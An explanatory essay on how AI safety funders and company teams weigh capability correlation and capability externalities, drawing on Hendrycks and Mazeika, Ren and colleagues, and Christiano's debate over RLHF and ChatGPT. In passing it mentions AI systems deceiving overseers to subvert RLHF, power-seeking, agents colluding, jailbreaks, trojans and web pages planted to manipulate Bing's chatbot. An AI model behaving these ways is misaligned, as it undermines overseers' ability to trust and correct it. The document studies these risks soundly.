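# Capability correlation as a criterion in AI safety grantmaking and company research portfolios

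## What capability correlation means, and who pays for AI safety research

Capability correlation is the degree to which scores on a measure of AI safety rise and fall with general capability across a set of AI models. Some properties that make AI systems safer tend to improve as developers build more capable models, while others stay the same or get worse. People often discuss this together with a separate issue, which is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Philanthropic foundations, government programmes and the safety teams of AI companies can take either issue into account when they divide limited funds and staff among safety projects.

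Suppose a grant officer can fund one of two safety proposals. The first aims to stop chatbots from repeating common misconceptions. The second aims to protect AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by running code or sending email) from attackers who adapt their attacks to each new defence. A model that knows more will usually repeat fewer falsehoods even without safety funding, but it is much less obvious that it will be harder to trick. An officer who believes this will fund the second proposal. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Safetywashing* that when a property improves with scale, safety researchers do better to leave it and work on problems that larger models will still have.

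The argument is weak because its forecast that a property "will improve anyway" is based on a pattern among models that companies have already trained. Some of those models had a good deal of safety work put into them. If a newer model is more truthful because its maker hired people to make it so, the pattern doesn't show that truthfulness would have improved without their work.

Few people make such choices, and some make them quickly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post for the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and a tiny number of advisers able to vet the proposals. A recruiter has reason to stress a shortage. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI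 and Biosecurity*, written by the head of that programme, describes a $10 million grant approved 12 days after the first conversation. A short rule for sorting proposals is useful to people in that position, so the rule needs to be stated exactly.

### Benchmarks, alignment, RLHF and interpretability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing models. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular errors. A general capabilities score combines a model's results on many ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into one number. Ren and colleagues built their score from twelve benchmarks, then checked how closely its ranking of models matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

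Alignment is harder to define. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) defines technical alignment as making a system's behaviour match the specification its designers intended. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the word for research that makes the systems themselves less hazardous, for example by addressing dishonesty and power-seeking. The breadth of the definition affects funding, because if alignment means giving people what they prefer, and people prefer cleverer assistants, then almost any improvement to a model counts as alignment. Ren and colleagues include this argument among several they call dubious, because they distrust all such reasoning until somebody has measured the correlation, but their own measurements supported it.

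Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method. People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The method depends on the raters' judgment, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, warns that a sufficiently capable system could subvert RLHF by deceiving the people who oversee it.

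Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A modest version is the probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers passing through the network as it runs to estimate, for example, whether the model is doing something harmful. In a more ambitious version, researchers try to break the network into parts that a person can understand and alter one at a time.

### Three separate tests

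Capability correlation shows whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability across models. It can be calculated from scores alone, but they are not enough to explain a high correlation. The safety property may improve as models become more capable, or the benchmark may actually be measuring capability. In the first case, a grant officer doesn't need to fund work on the property. In the second, the property may be as weak as ever, and the right grant might be one for a better benchmark. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for alignment, noting that if dangerous edge cases do persist in more capable models, current benchmarks fail to capture them. They add that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

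A capability externality is a gain in general AI capability that results from research done for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores better than A on a safety measure and about the same on general tasks. Model C scores better than A on both. The work that produced model C has a capability externality. Its effect on overall safety is unclear because a more capable system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. Researchers need to measure their method's effect on general tasks as well as on the safety goal to tell whether they have made a model like B or like C.

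Correlation and externality can lead to opposite funding decisions. Anomaly detection is the task of noticing that an input is unlike the training data. In the data that Hendrycks and Mazeika present, it is positively correlated with capability, since image classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy are also better at detecting anomalies. But researchers have found ways to improve anomaly detection without raising accuracy much. A grant officer who went by correlation alone would reject such a project, expecting better classifiers to bring the improvement in time, while one who went by externality would fund it because it improves safety with little gain in capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour the work. They also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, which advises redirecting effort away from correlated properties. That advice tends to count against such projects, though the paper also calls for methods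 that improve safety more than capability.

For a funder, neglectedness is the degree to which work would go undone without its money. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word more loosely, for how underexplored a problem is. The two senses can differ, because grants may pay for most of the people in a field that looks crowded, and a company may be about to staff one that looks empty. Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning signs are still useful to a grant officer. They say a problem is more likely to be neglected if it concerns values that markets do not reward, rare but very damaging events, small harms to everyone, or the far future. The lack of a commercial motive is therefore evidence of neglect, but not proof, because companies do some safety work that earns them nothing.

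The table below applies the tests to four kinds of work. "Clear" means the evidence points one way, "disputed" means there are serious arguments on both sides, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to argue either way.

| Kind of work | Does the safety measure rise with capability? | Does the research advance capability? | Would companies do it without a grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Clear: yes | Clear: yes | Clear: yes |
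| Interpretability | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed |
| Hard capability benchmarks | Clear: yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Defence against adaptive attackers | Unknown | Disputed | Disputed |

RLHF is easy to classify. More capable models do better on benchmarks of what human judges prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the research also advances capability, since users prefer smarter models and training on their preferences therefore makes a model more generally able. They don't measure the gain, and its size is open to debate, but it is hard to doubt that there is one when developers use RLHF for summarising, answering questions and writing code. The area is not neglected either, since companies have business reasons to use human feedback in search engines, advertising and machine translation. However, sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was worse in the more capable models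 that Ren and colleagues tested, so an officer should not read the "yes" in the first cell as covering everything that RLHF might be expected to fix.

Capability correlation is hard to measure for interpretability, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Open Philanthropy was still asking researchers to create some the following year. In the same call, it described interpretability's real-world applications as limited, with few cases in which looking inside a model beat methods that ignore its internals. With so little practical use, interpretability has had little chance to make models more capable. That could change, since an insight that lets a researcher steer a model might also let an engineer improve one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, so companies would do some of this work unaided, but philanthropists still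 see a gap. UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice from the University of California, Santa Cruz, advertises interpretability awards from Schmidt Sciences of $300,000 to $1 million each.

Scores on a hard capability benchmark, such as a set of research-level problems in mathematics or biology, rise with capability by design. Safety portfolios include these benchmarks because governments and companies want to know what a model can do before they decide what safeguards it needs. The sign of the correlation depends on whether a high or low score counts as safe. Ren and colleagues treated a low score as safe on a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, and found a strongly negative correlation with capability.

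Whether building such a benchmark advances capability depends on how developers use it. Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark both sets up a competition among developers and gives policymakers a diagnosis they can act on. People see a benchmark as a target that speeds up the field or as a warning instrument, depending on which function they stress. On neglect, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that there is often little commercial incentive to produce public data on trends in AI. That is plausible, but the argument applies less well to difficult test problems, which a company can use to improve its own products.

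The grant officer preferred the proposal on defence against adaptive attackers, but the evidence for it is thinner than that preference suggests. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The attacks came from ready-made collections, and nobody had tuned them to each model, so the finding is only suggestive about attackers who adapt.

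The same paper sets out both positions on externality. One is that robustness concerns rare corner cases, so it need not raise average performance. The other is that robustness requires better internal representations, which would raise performance everywhere. Self-driving cars are the standard example for the second view, because unreliability keeps them off the roads. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to stop embarrassing jailbreaks than to prepare for a failure so rare that no customer has seen it yet.

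### The funders and the companies

Coefficient Giving advises donors and makes grants across many causes. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its giving to all causes in 2025 was just over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of the AI safety commitments pay out over several years. For example, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy models, covers two years. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving described its share of AI safety philanthropy as concentrated and invited others to correct its blind spots. A mistaken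 rule at Coefficient Giving would therefore affect a large part of the field.

Schmidt Sciences is the research philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI offers awards in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, each for one to three years. The call gives no total budget for the programme.

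Public funders include the US National Science Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. The foundation is a federal agency that supports basic research, mostly at universities, on the advice of outside reviewers. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, does its own safety research and funds research elsewhere.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini models respectively, each employ safety researchers. These teams receive a share of the company's staff and computing power rather than applying to outside funders. The people who set that share also decide how fast to build the next model. The test of neglectedness seems odd inside such a company, because it depends on what companies would do anyway, and the team's own manager decides that.

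### Intent, practice and effect

A call for proposals is a funder's published invitation to apply, with its scope, exclusions and preferences. It is evidence of what the funder intended when the call was published. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It also said that it would support some work outside the list, and that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators already knew, so the 21 areas are not a reliable guide to where the money went. A company's published research agenda is likewise evidence of what the company intends to do.

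Grant records give an incomplete picture of what funders support. A general support grant pays for whatever the organisation does next, and the database may list only a name and a sum. Titles can also mislead. Ren and colleagues count grant applications among the sources of safetywashing, their word for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, because researchers who want safety money have a reason to describe their work in safety terms. A tally of grants by title will therefore tend to overstate how much of the portfolio is safety work. For companies, the nearest equivalents are staff lists and published papers, and a count of papers misses unpublished work.

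Evidence that funding made a difference is scarcer, because it requires some idea of what would have happened without the money. Coefficient Giving's list of successes includes Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Stanford that is now regularly used to test frontier models before release, and the training programme MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. These results don't show how many of the alumni would have entered the field anyway, or whether the ones who joined AI companies made the models there safer, more capable, or both.

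## The rule against safety research that advances capabilities

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, so that defences against hostile nanotechnology, for instance, arrive before the weapons. He called this differential technological development. According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom proposed it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The entry extends the idea from technologies to any progress that raises or lowers risk.

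Bostrom also wanted more money for programmes against specific dangers, such as tracking asteroids and monitoring epidemics. Those are easy cases because monitoring the danger doesn't increase it. In machine learning, the hazard and the protection are often features of the same model, so a technique that strengthens one may also strengthen the other.

Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside adapted the idea to this situation in *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of five forum posts. One of the series' three principles is that large-scale safety research should avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the technical version in their paper the same year, citing Bostrom where they urge safety researchers to improve safety "differentially". Their rule is narrower than Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies. They leave general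 capabilities to the rest of the field, ask only that safety researchers not add to them, and don't claim that capabilities are bad in themselves.

The size of the field matters to the argument. *Pragmatic AI Safety* was an attempt to bring ordinary machine-learning researchers into safety, and its premise was that safety research that advances capabilities "is not safely scalable to a broader research community". A small group motivated only by preventing catastrophe might make careful exceptions, but thousands of academics who build careers on better benchmark scores are less likely to, and even small capability gains would add up across their papers.

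### How the rule works

To apply the rule, a researcher first needs a definition of general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term to mean a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments, and its reasoning on typical problems, not its skill at every task that could be defined mathematically. A narrow application can therefore improve without counting as a gain in general capability.

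Next, the researcher measures the method's effect on the safety goal, then on a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or an agent's score in Atari games.

A safety gain that arrives with a matching capability gain does not count, for two reasons. First, extra capability has mixed effects on safety, as with the imaginary model C. Second, Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety more than ordinary progress would have done "by default". If better models are usually more robust, a researcher who produces a better model with the usual extra robustness has done what capability researchers were already doing.

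They call the target a better "safety-capabilities ratio", but they use the phrase loosely and give no formula. Their argument about defaults suggests one:

excess safety gain = safety gain − (trend × capability gain)

The trend is the number of points of safety that ordinary models gain for each point of capability. A method improves the balance if its safety gain is larger than the trend predicts from its capability gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a stricter standard to more cautious researchers, which is that the capability gain itself should be close to zero. If the trend is one for one, a method that adds 15 points of safety and 10 of capability has an excess of 5 points of safety, so it improves the balance but fails the stricter standard. A funder that adopted the rule would therefore have to say which standard it meant.

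The formula also has a weakness. A method that damaged a model's general ability but left its safety score unchanged would show a positive excess, although few developers would want to use it. The paper separately considers whether a method reduces performance so much that competitive pressure would lead companies to drop it.

### Two hypothetical methods

Suppose Method A raises a model's score for detecting unusual inputs from 80 to 90 without changing its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, where 80 means that the detector rates a random unusual input as stranger than a random ordinary one 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50. Method B raises both accuracy and robustness by 10 points, in a field where ordinary models gain a point of robustness for every point of accuracy.

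Method A has an excess safety gain of 10 points and no measured capability gain, so it passes both standards. Method B gives its users a more robust model, but its excess safety gain is zero. Under the rule, B's effect on overall safety is unclear, though not necessarily harmful, and B should be funded from outside the safety budget.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before being adapted to a task, is one real technique that resembles B. It makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote a 2019 paper on the subject. But waiting for such techniques may not be enough. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth of their posts, Hendrycks and Woodside observe that extending the trend to 100% accuracy would not come close to solving the detection of unusual inputs, even without an adversary. On that view,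 work like Method A is still needed.

How A should be judged depends on later uses that the two measurements can't capture. It would help to know whether A's inventors found a better warning signal in a fixed model or retrained the model. Keeping the model fixed leaves little room for general improvement. Hendrycks and Woodside think the retraining methods don't help general capability much either, but they were judging the methods they knew in 2022.

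A reviewer would also want to know whether engineers could use A to choose training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might be useful for active learning, which means picking out the examples a model would learn most from. Hendrycks and Mazeika raised this possibility about their own detection research and thought it minor because active learning was not very powerful at the time. If it became powerful, A would have a capability externality that its original results did not show.

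The effect on deployment is also unknown, since a company with a good detector might release a model sooner than it would without one. The paper acknowledges that safety work can create false confidence and says the field should guard against it. In the paper's second step, the researcher asks whether a method "can be used" to increase general capabilities, but an accuracy test shows only whether the method did so in that test.

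### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their analysis into a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in about their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently limit humanity's potential.) Eight of the sheet's 15 items concern long-term effects on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for other comments.

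The six items on balance begin with two written answers. In one the researcher explains how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In the other, labelled "Red Teaming", the researcher argues the opposite case and names a way in which the work could hasten general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The remaining four are boxes to tick. The researcher ticks them if the work:

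- advances tasks that capability researchers usually study;
- helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness;
- concerns a skill that general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts in people;
- improves safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

The box about human skills tests for correlation, not externality. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022) used people as a rough guide to which abilities go together, two years before Ren and colleagues calculated correlations across AI models. The guide is imperfect, since a model may have a very different mixture of strengths from a person. According to the form, no single tick is decisive.

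Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples show how much discretion remains. On the sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to fool it, they acknowledged that other researchers had used the technique to improve language models. They left the capability boxes empty because the improvement was a one-off and was not part of the paper. For *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally, they disclosed that the researchers had made a popular software library faster at generating text from GPT-2. They wrote that this contributed to capabilities research, but that it was a minor part of the work and similar tools already existed, so they again left the box for general goals empty. They did the same for their detection paper after raising the point about active learning.

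Each of these decisions is defensible, but in all three sheets the graders describe a way the research could advance capabilities and then decide that the effect is too small or too remote to record. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also co-written two of the three papers.

### Recommended and discouraged research

The rule is easier to apply to whole areas of research than to single papers. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend twelve areas and assess the likely capability externalities of each. The table gives their reasoning, except for the concern about training data, which comes from the X-Risk Sheet.

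| Area | Why they expect little capability gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power aversion | A model that avoids gaining power has fewer options, so it tends to become less capable | Armies and companies may not want the limit |
| Honesty | The aim is a model that asserts only what it holds to be true, which need not know more | Lie detectors may uncover knowledge that makes a model more useful |
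| Moral decision-making | Models learn lasting values, such as wellbeing and impartiality, instead of users' tastes | Researchers may build better world models to predict consequences |
| Automated moral philosophy | Researchers apply existing abilities to one subject | Poorly directed work may advance research ability in general |
| Adversarial robustness | Nearly all methods for image models fail to raise ordinary accuracy, and some lower it sharply | Trick examples written by people seem to improve language models generally |
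| Anomaly detection | Most researchers take a fixed model and extract a better warning score | Detectors may help engineers choose training data |
| Interpretable uncertainty | Many methods correct a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy | Some scoring methods reward accuracy as well |
| Trojans (hidden behaviour with a secret trigger) | Attack methods are too specialised to transfer | They name nothing specific |
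| Transparency | Findings had not helped anyone improve models | A broad definition lets in studies of how capabilities grow with scale |
| Cyberdefence | Most of the work is engineering on top of existing models | Researchers may produce tools for attack |
| Forecasting aids for political leaders | Most of the work is engineering on top of existing models | Better prediction may amount to better general intelligence |
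| Cooperative AI | Researchers can give agents a disposition to cooperate | Agents may just get better at games, or learn to collude |

These reasons vary in strength. The case for adversarial robustness is based on a pattern in published results. The case for honesty is largely a matter of definition, and a project could be called honesty research without meeting that definition. The case for transparency is the least reassuring, because if transparency research hasn't advanced capabilities because its findings haven't been useful, more useful findings could remove the reason for recommending it.

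An area with a low externality is not necessarily neglected either. Hendrycks and Woodside rate neglectedness separately, on a scale of one to three. They give adversarial robustness and transparency a one because many people already work on them, and automated moral philosophy a three, commenting that no one was working on it. A funder could therefore reasonably turn down a robustness project that satisfied the rule.

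The work Hendrycks and Mazeika discourage is often similar to work they recommend. They warn against training models on people's preferences about tasks, the basis of RLHF, and propose modelling enduring human values instead. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to pursue calibration and honesty but not accuracy, since a more accurate model is plainly more capable. Under this rule, a project to stop chatbots repeating misconceptions could get the model to admit uncertainty but not teach it more facts.

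They are also wary of systems for general research, truth-seeking or "contemplation", even when the stated purpose is moral or philosophical. A system that improved moral reasoning by improving all reasoning would also be useful for building the next model.

### Using the rule to review proposals

The two-step procedure suits researchers who already have results, but a grant officer reviews plans and cannot test the accuracy of a model that does not exist yet. The officer could instead use the list of areas, or require capability measurements before and after the project. The authors propose neither, though Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped their guide would help interested parties assess research as well as conduct it.

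Even with good measurements, externalities are hard to foresee. The proposed safeguards are the devil's-advocate answer on the X-Risk Sheet and a willingness to change course. Hendrycks and Woodside write that any of their research areas may need curtailing if it produces unacceptable externalities, and that people should discourage work on forecasting aids if it begins to advance general capabilities. This is sensible, but engineers can keep using a published method after a funder stops paying for the research behind it.

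The boundary of "general capability" is also unclear. The X-Risk Sheet lists helpfulness, efficiency and following clear instructions among its general goals, and much practical safety engineering affects at least one of them. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" treats the sheet's boxes as evidence to weigh along with everything else. That allows for hard cases, but two reasonable reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same proposal.

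The choice of baseline can also reverse a verdict. Suppose an ordinary image model has 90% accuracy, a more robust version has 60%, and a researcher raises the robust version to 75% without losing robustness. This is a pure capability gain over the earlier robust model, but compared with the ordinary model, it gives the same protection as before with half the loss in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika would surely welcome it, because they urge researchers to reduce the drawbacks of safety features so that developers will adopt them. But their two steps do not specify which baseline to use, so a reviewer who applied them mechanically could reject the project.

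Self-assessment is the hardest of these problems to fix within the questionnaire. Applicants know their methods best, but they also want the money. Requiring measurements helps because a reviewer can check a number more easily than a promise, but it helps less if the applicant chooses the test. Method A's inventors could report unchanged accuracy on ImageNet without trying the tasks their method might affect. Reviewers would get better evidence from the same form if they chose the capability tests themselves or asked a rival researcher to write the devil's-advocate answer.

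Applicants may also accept that their work advances capabilities and ask for an exception. Some would argue that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected and tractable problems don't require such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them. Other applicants would argue that a well-intentioned laboratory should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and add that even a lasting lead might reduce risk less than putting the same resources into safety. Both replies bear on whether the side effects of safety research on capabilities do harm on balance, which other researchers dispute. The reply about available alternatives is more useful to a reviewer, who can ask the applicant why they chose this project over one that doesn't advance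 capabilities.

The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy both supported Hendrycks through fellowships while he was working on these ideas, according to the acknowledgements in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. The fellowships don't show that either funder accepted the rule. A 2023 funding call from the National Science Foundation is better evidence, because its terms excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance.

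## Whether speeding up capabilities makes alignment research harmful on balance

A reviewer applying the stricter of Hendrycks and Mazeika's two standards rejects any safety project that noticeably advances capabilities, however much it improves safety. Other researchers think a large gain in safety can justify some acceleration. To judge whether the gain does so for a particular project, a funder has to express both effects in the same unit.

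Suppose a project lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by s percentage points through its direct effect on safety, and also brings dangerous capabilities forward by t days. Suppose too that each day of delay lowers the probability by d points, because people use the time to prepare. Then

net reduction in risk = s − (t × d)

and the project helps if s is larger than t × d. To take some invented numbers, let s be 0.05 points, t be 3 days and d be 0.2 points a month. Three days is a tenth of a month, so the acceleration costs 0.02 points and the project still lowers the risk by 0.03. It would break even at 7.5 days. A funder who valued a month of delay at 0.5 points would find that the same project only broke even at 3 days.

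Both s and t are differences from what would have happened without the project. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the project's effects are only the safety benefit and the acceleration that come from having the method six months earlier.

Nobody can measure s or d, and people can only guess at t. Critics of RLHF think t was large, or that s was close to zero because the method will fail on dangerous systems. Its defenders answer that t was days or weeks, and that d is small when the danger is still years away.

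### RLHF and ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, and he still stood by his reasons. He had wanted to study harder techniques, in which AI systems help people judge work they can't easily judge alone. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that any training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so he set out to show that RLHF, the simpler technique, worked. At OpenAI, a team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

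Christiano argued that researchers learn more about how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fails by building it than by predicting its failures, and that they can't easily persuade others to work on those failures before anyone has seen them. Components of RLHF are also used in two more ambitious proposals, debate and recursive reward modelling. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate other AI systems. Christiano also thought that an alignment community that avoided every commercially interesting problem would have little engineering experience when the need arose.

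On how much this work sped up capabilities, he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about the effect of both RLHF and his early work on training language models. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

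The post appeared about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. One commenter, whom Christiano's footnote calls Oliver, was baffled by the remark about the bottom line. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which he thought was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. After UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

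Christiano replied that ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. He thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Oliver assumed total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably willing to accept. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks) would have come one to four weeks later. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does and gave some weight to the possibility of a much more intense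 race. Another commenter thought the investment total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined.

The next table converts these guesses into the safety benefit needed to offset them, using the invented value of 0.2 points per month of delay.

| Who made the guess | What it covers | Acceleration | Safety benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His RLHF and language-model work, 2017–2020 | A few days (3 in this sum) | 0.02 points |
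| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.05–0.19 points |
| Oliver | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.37–0.75 points |
| Oliver | The part due to RLHF, at half of ChatGPT's effect | 4–8 weeks | 0.19–0.37 points |

Oliver said "at least" half, so the last row is his minimum. The project in the earlier example, with a benefit of 0.05 points, would pass easily on Christiano's estimate for his own work but fail on Oliver's estimate for RLHF.

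### What would have happened without RLHF

The table depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Two earlier OpenAI models offered a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter who had tried text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better at dialogue, while another thought ChatGPT was roughly equal to text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two earlier models, so the difference between them may not be due to RLHF alone.

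In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known to users as Sydney, as a further test. He called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly. He took Sydney to be the best a company could do without RLHF, based on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano's side answered that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages to manipulate it.

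One participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly and does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. That would fit most of the evidence on both sides. It also supports Oliver's case, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries a good deal about its worst answers.

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, someone else might have developed the method. Christiano argued that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or found something equally good. Oliver replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if people had warned him about the commercial effects. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no ties to the original researchers. He knew of none at capabilities-focused labs except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

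*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post that quotes Christiano's passage on the bottom line, describes as dangerous the argument that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do similar work. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in science, and that a negative effect has to be weighed against the positive ones.

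I think he is right that replacement can't by itself turn a good project into a bad one, because it shrinks s and t together. But it doesn't have to shrink them equally. The early start was worth most if safety researchers used it to make progress on harder problems, and Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate to become interesting with much smaller models and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He acknowledged that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches suited to small models. He found this the most convincing argument against the impact of the RLHF work, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about ChatGPT.

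### Incidental gains and deliberate scaling

Christiano makes his wider case in two long comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a forum post with excerpts from the journalist Connie Loizos's interview with OpenAI's chief executive. The comments dispute Altman's claim that progress on capabilities let OpenAI make its systems safer, and vice versa. They are almost certainly Christiano's, since another participant refers to his early work on human feedback.

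In his comments, Christiano rejected the idea that smarter AI is safer AI. He cared about how safe a system is by the time it reaches a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't help. But he thought that refusing all safety work with capability externalities would be a mistake, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays. He preferred a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability to a project that yields one of safety and none of capability. His formula was safety progress minus some multiple of the acceleration, which is equivalent to the sum above.

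The main reply's author defended the rule on grounds that also appear in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. He conceded that the balance of safety and capability determines whether a project is good or bad, but doubted that researchers could be trusted to judge it. He argued that they should aim for almost no capability gain because they work under competitive pressure and have reasons to overrate their own projects. His example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that an OpenAI alignment team trained with human feedback. He believed it had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier.

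The two also meant different things by capability. Christiano pointed out that false statements and unreliable behaviour keep companies from deploying AI, so honesty and robustness research makes products more valuable. His opponent replied that a more valuable product isn't necessarily more capable, and that a safer system's extra commercial appeal has little effect on risk. Christiano's broader meaning works better for the sum, because t includes acceleration from any cause. Most of the harm Oliver attributed to ChatGPT came through investment, which an accuracy test would not measure.

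Christiano was much more sympathetic to a narrower objection, which Hendrycks and Mazeika share, that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models sooner just to study safety problems on them. Building such models deliberately advances capabilities, so it speeds up progress more than research that does so only as a side effect. Giving it up only postpones some research, whereas a permanent ban on research with capability side effects would rule out some of the most useful work. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI more by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which they intended as a large advance, than through any by-product of safety research.

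Some proposals fall between the two kinds. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a project to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, whose answers nobody can check against a known truth. The project's organisers believe that better conceptual reasoning would help AI systems contribute more to safety than to capabilities research. The capability gain is the purpose of this work, so a funder can't treat that gain as an afterthought. Hendrycks and Mazeika have doubts about systems for "contemplation", so they would presumably want strong evidence that the ability was as specialised as the organisers hope.

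### Interpretability

Commenters on the Altman transcript also disagreed about interpretability. Christiano wrote that interpretability work often has a capabilities externality far from zero, especially when it reveals something meaningful about a model's internals.

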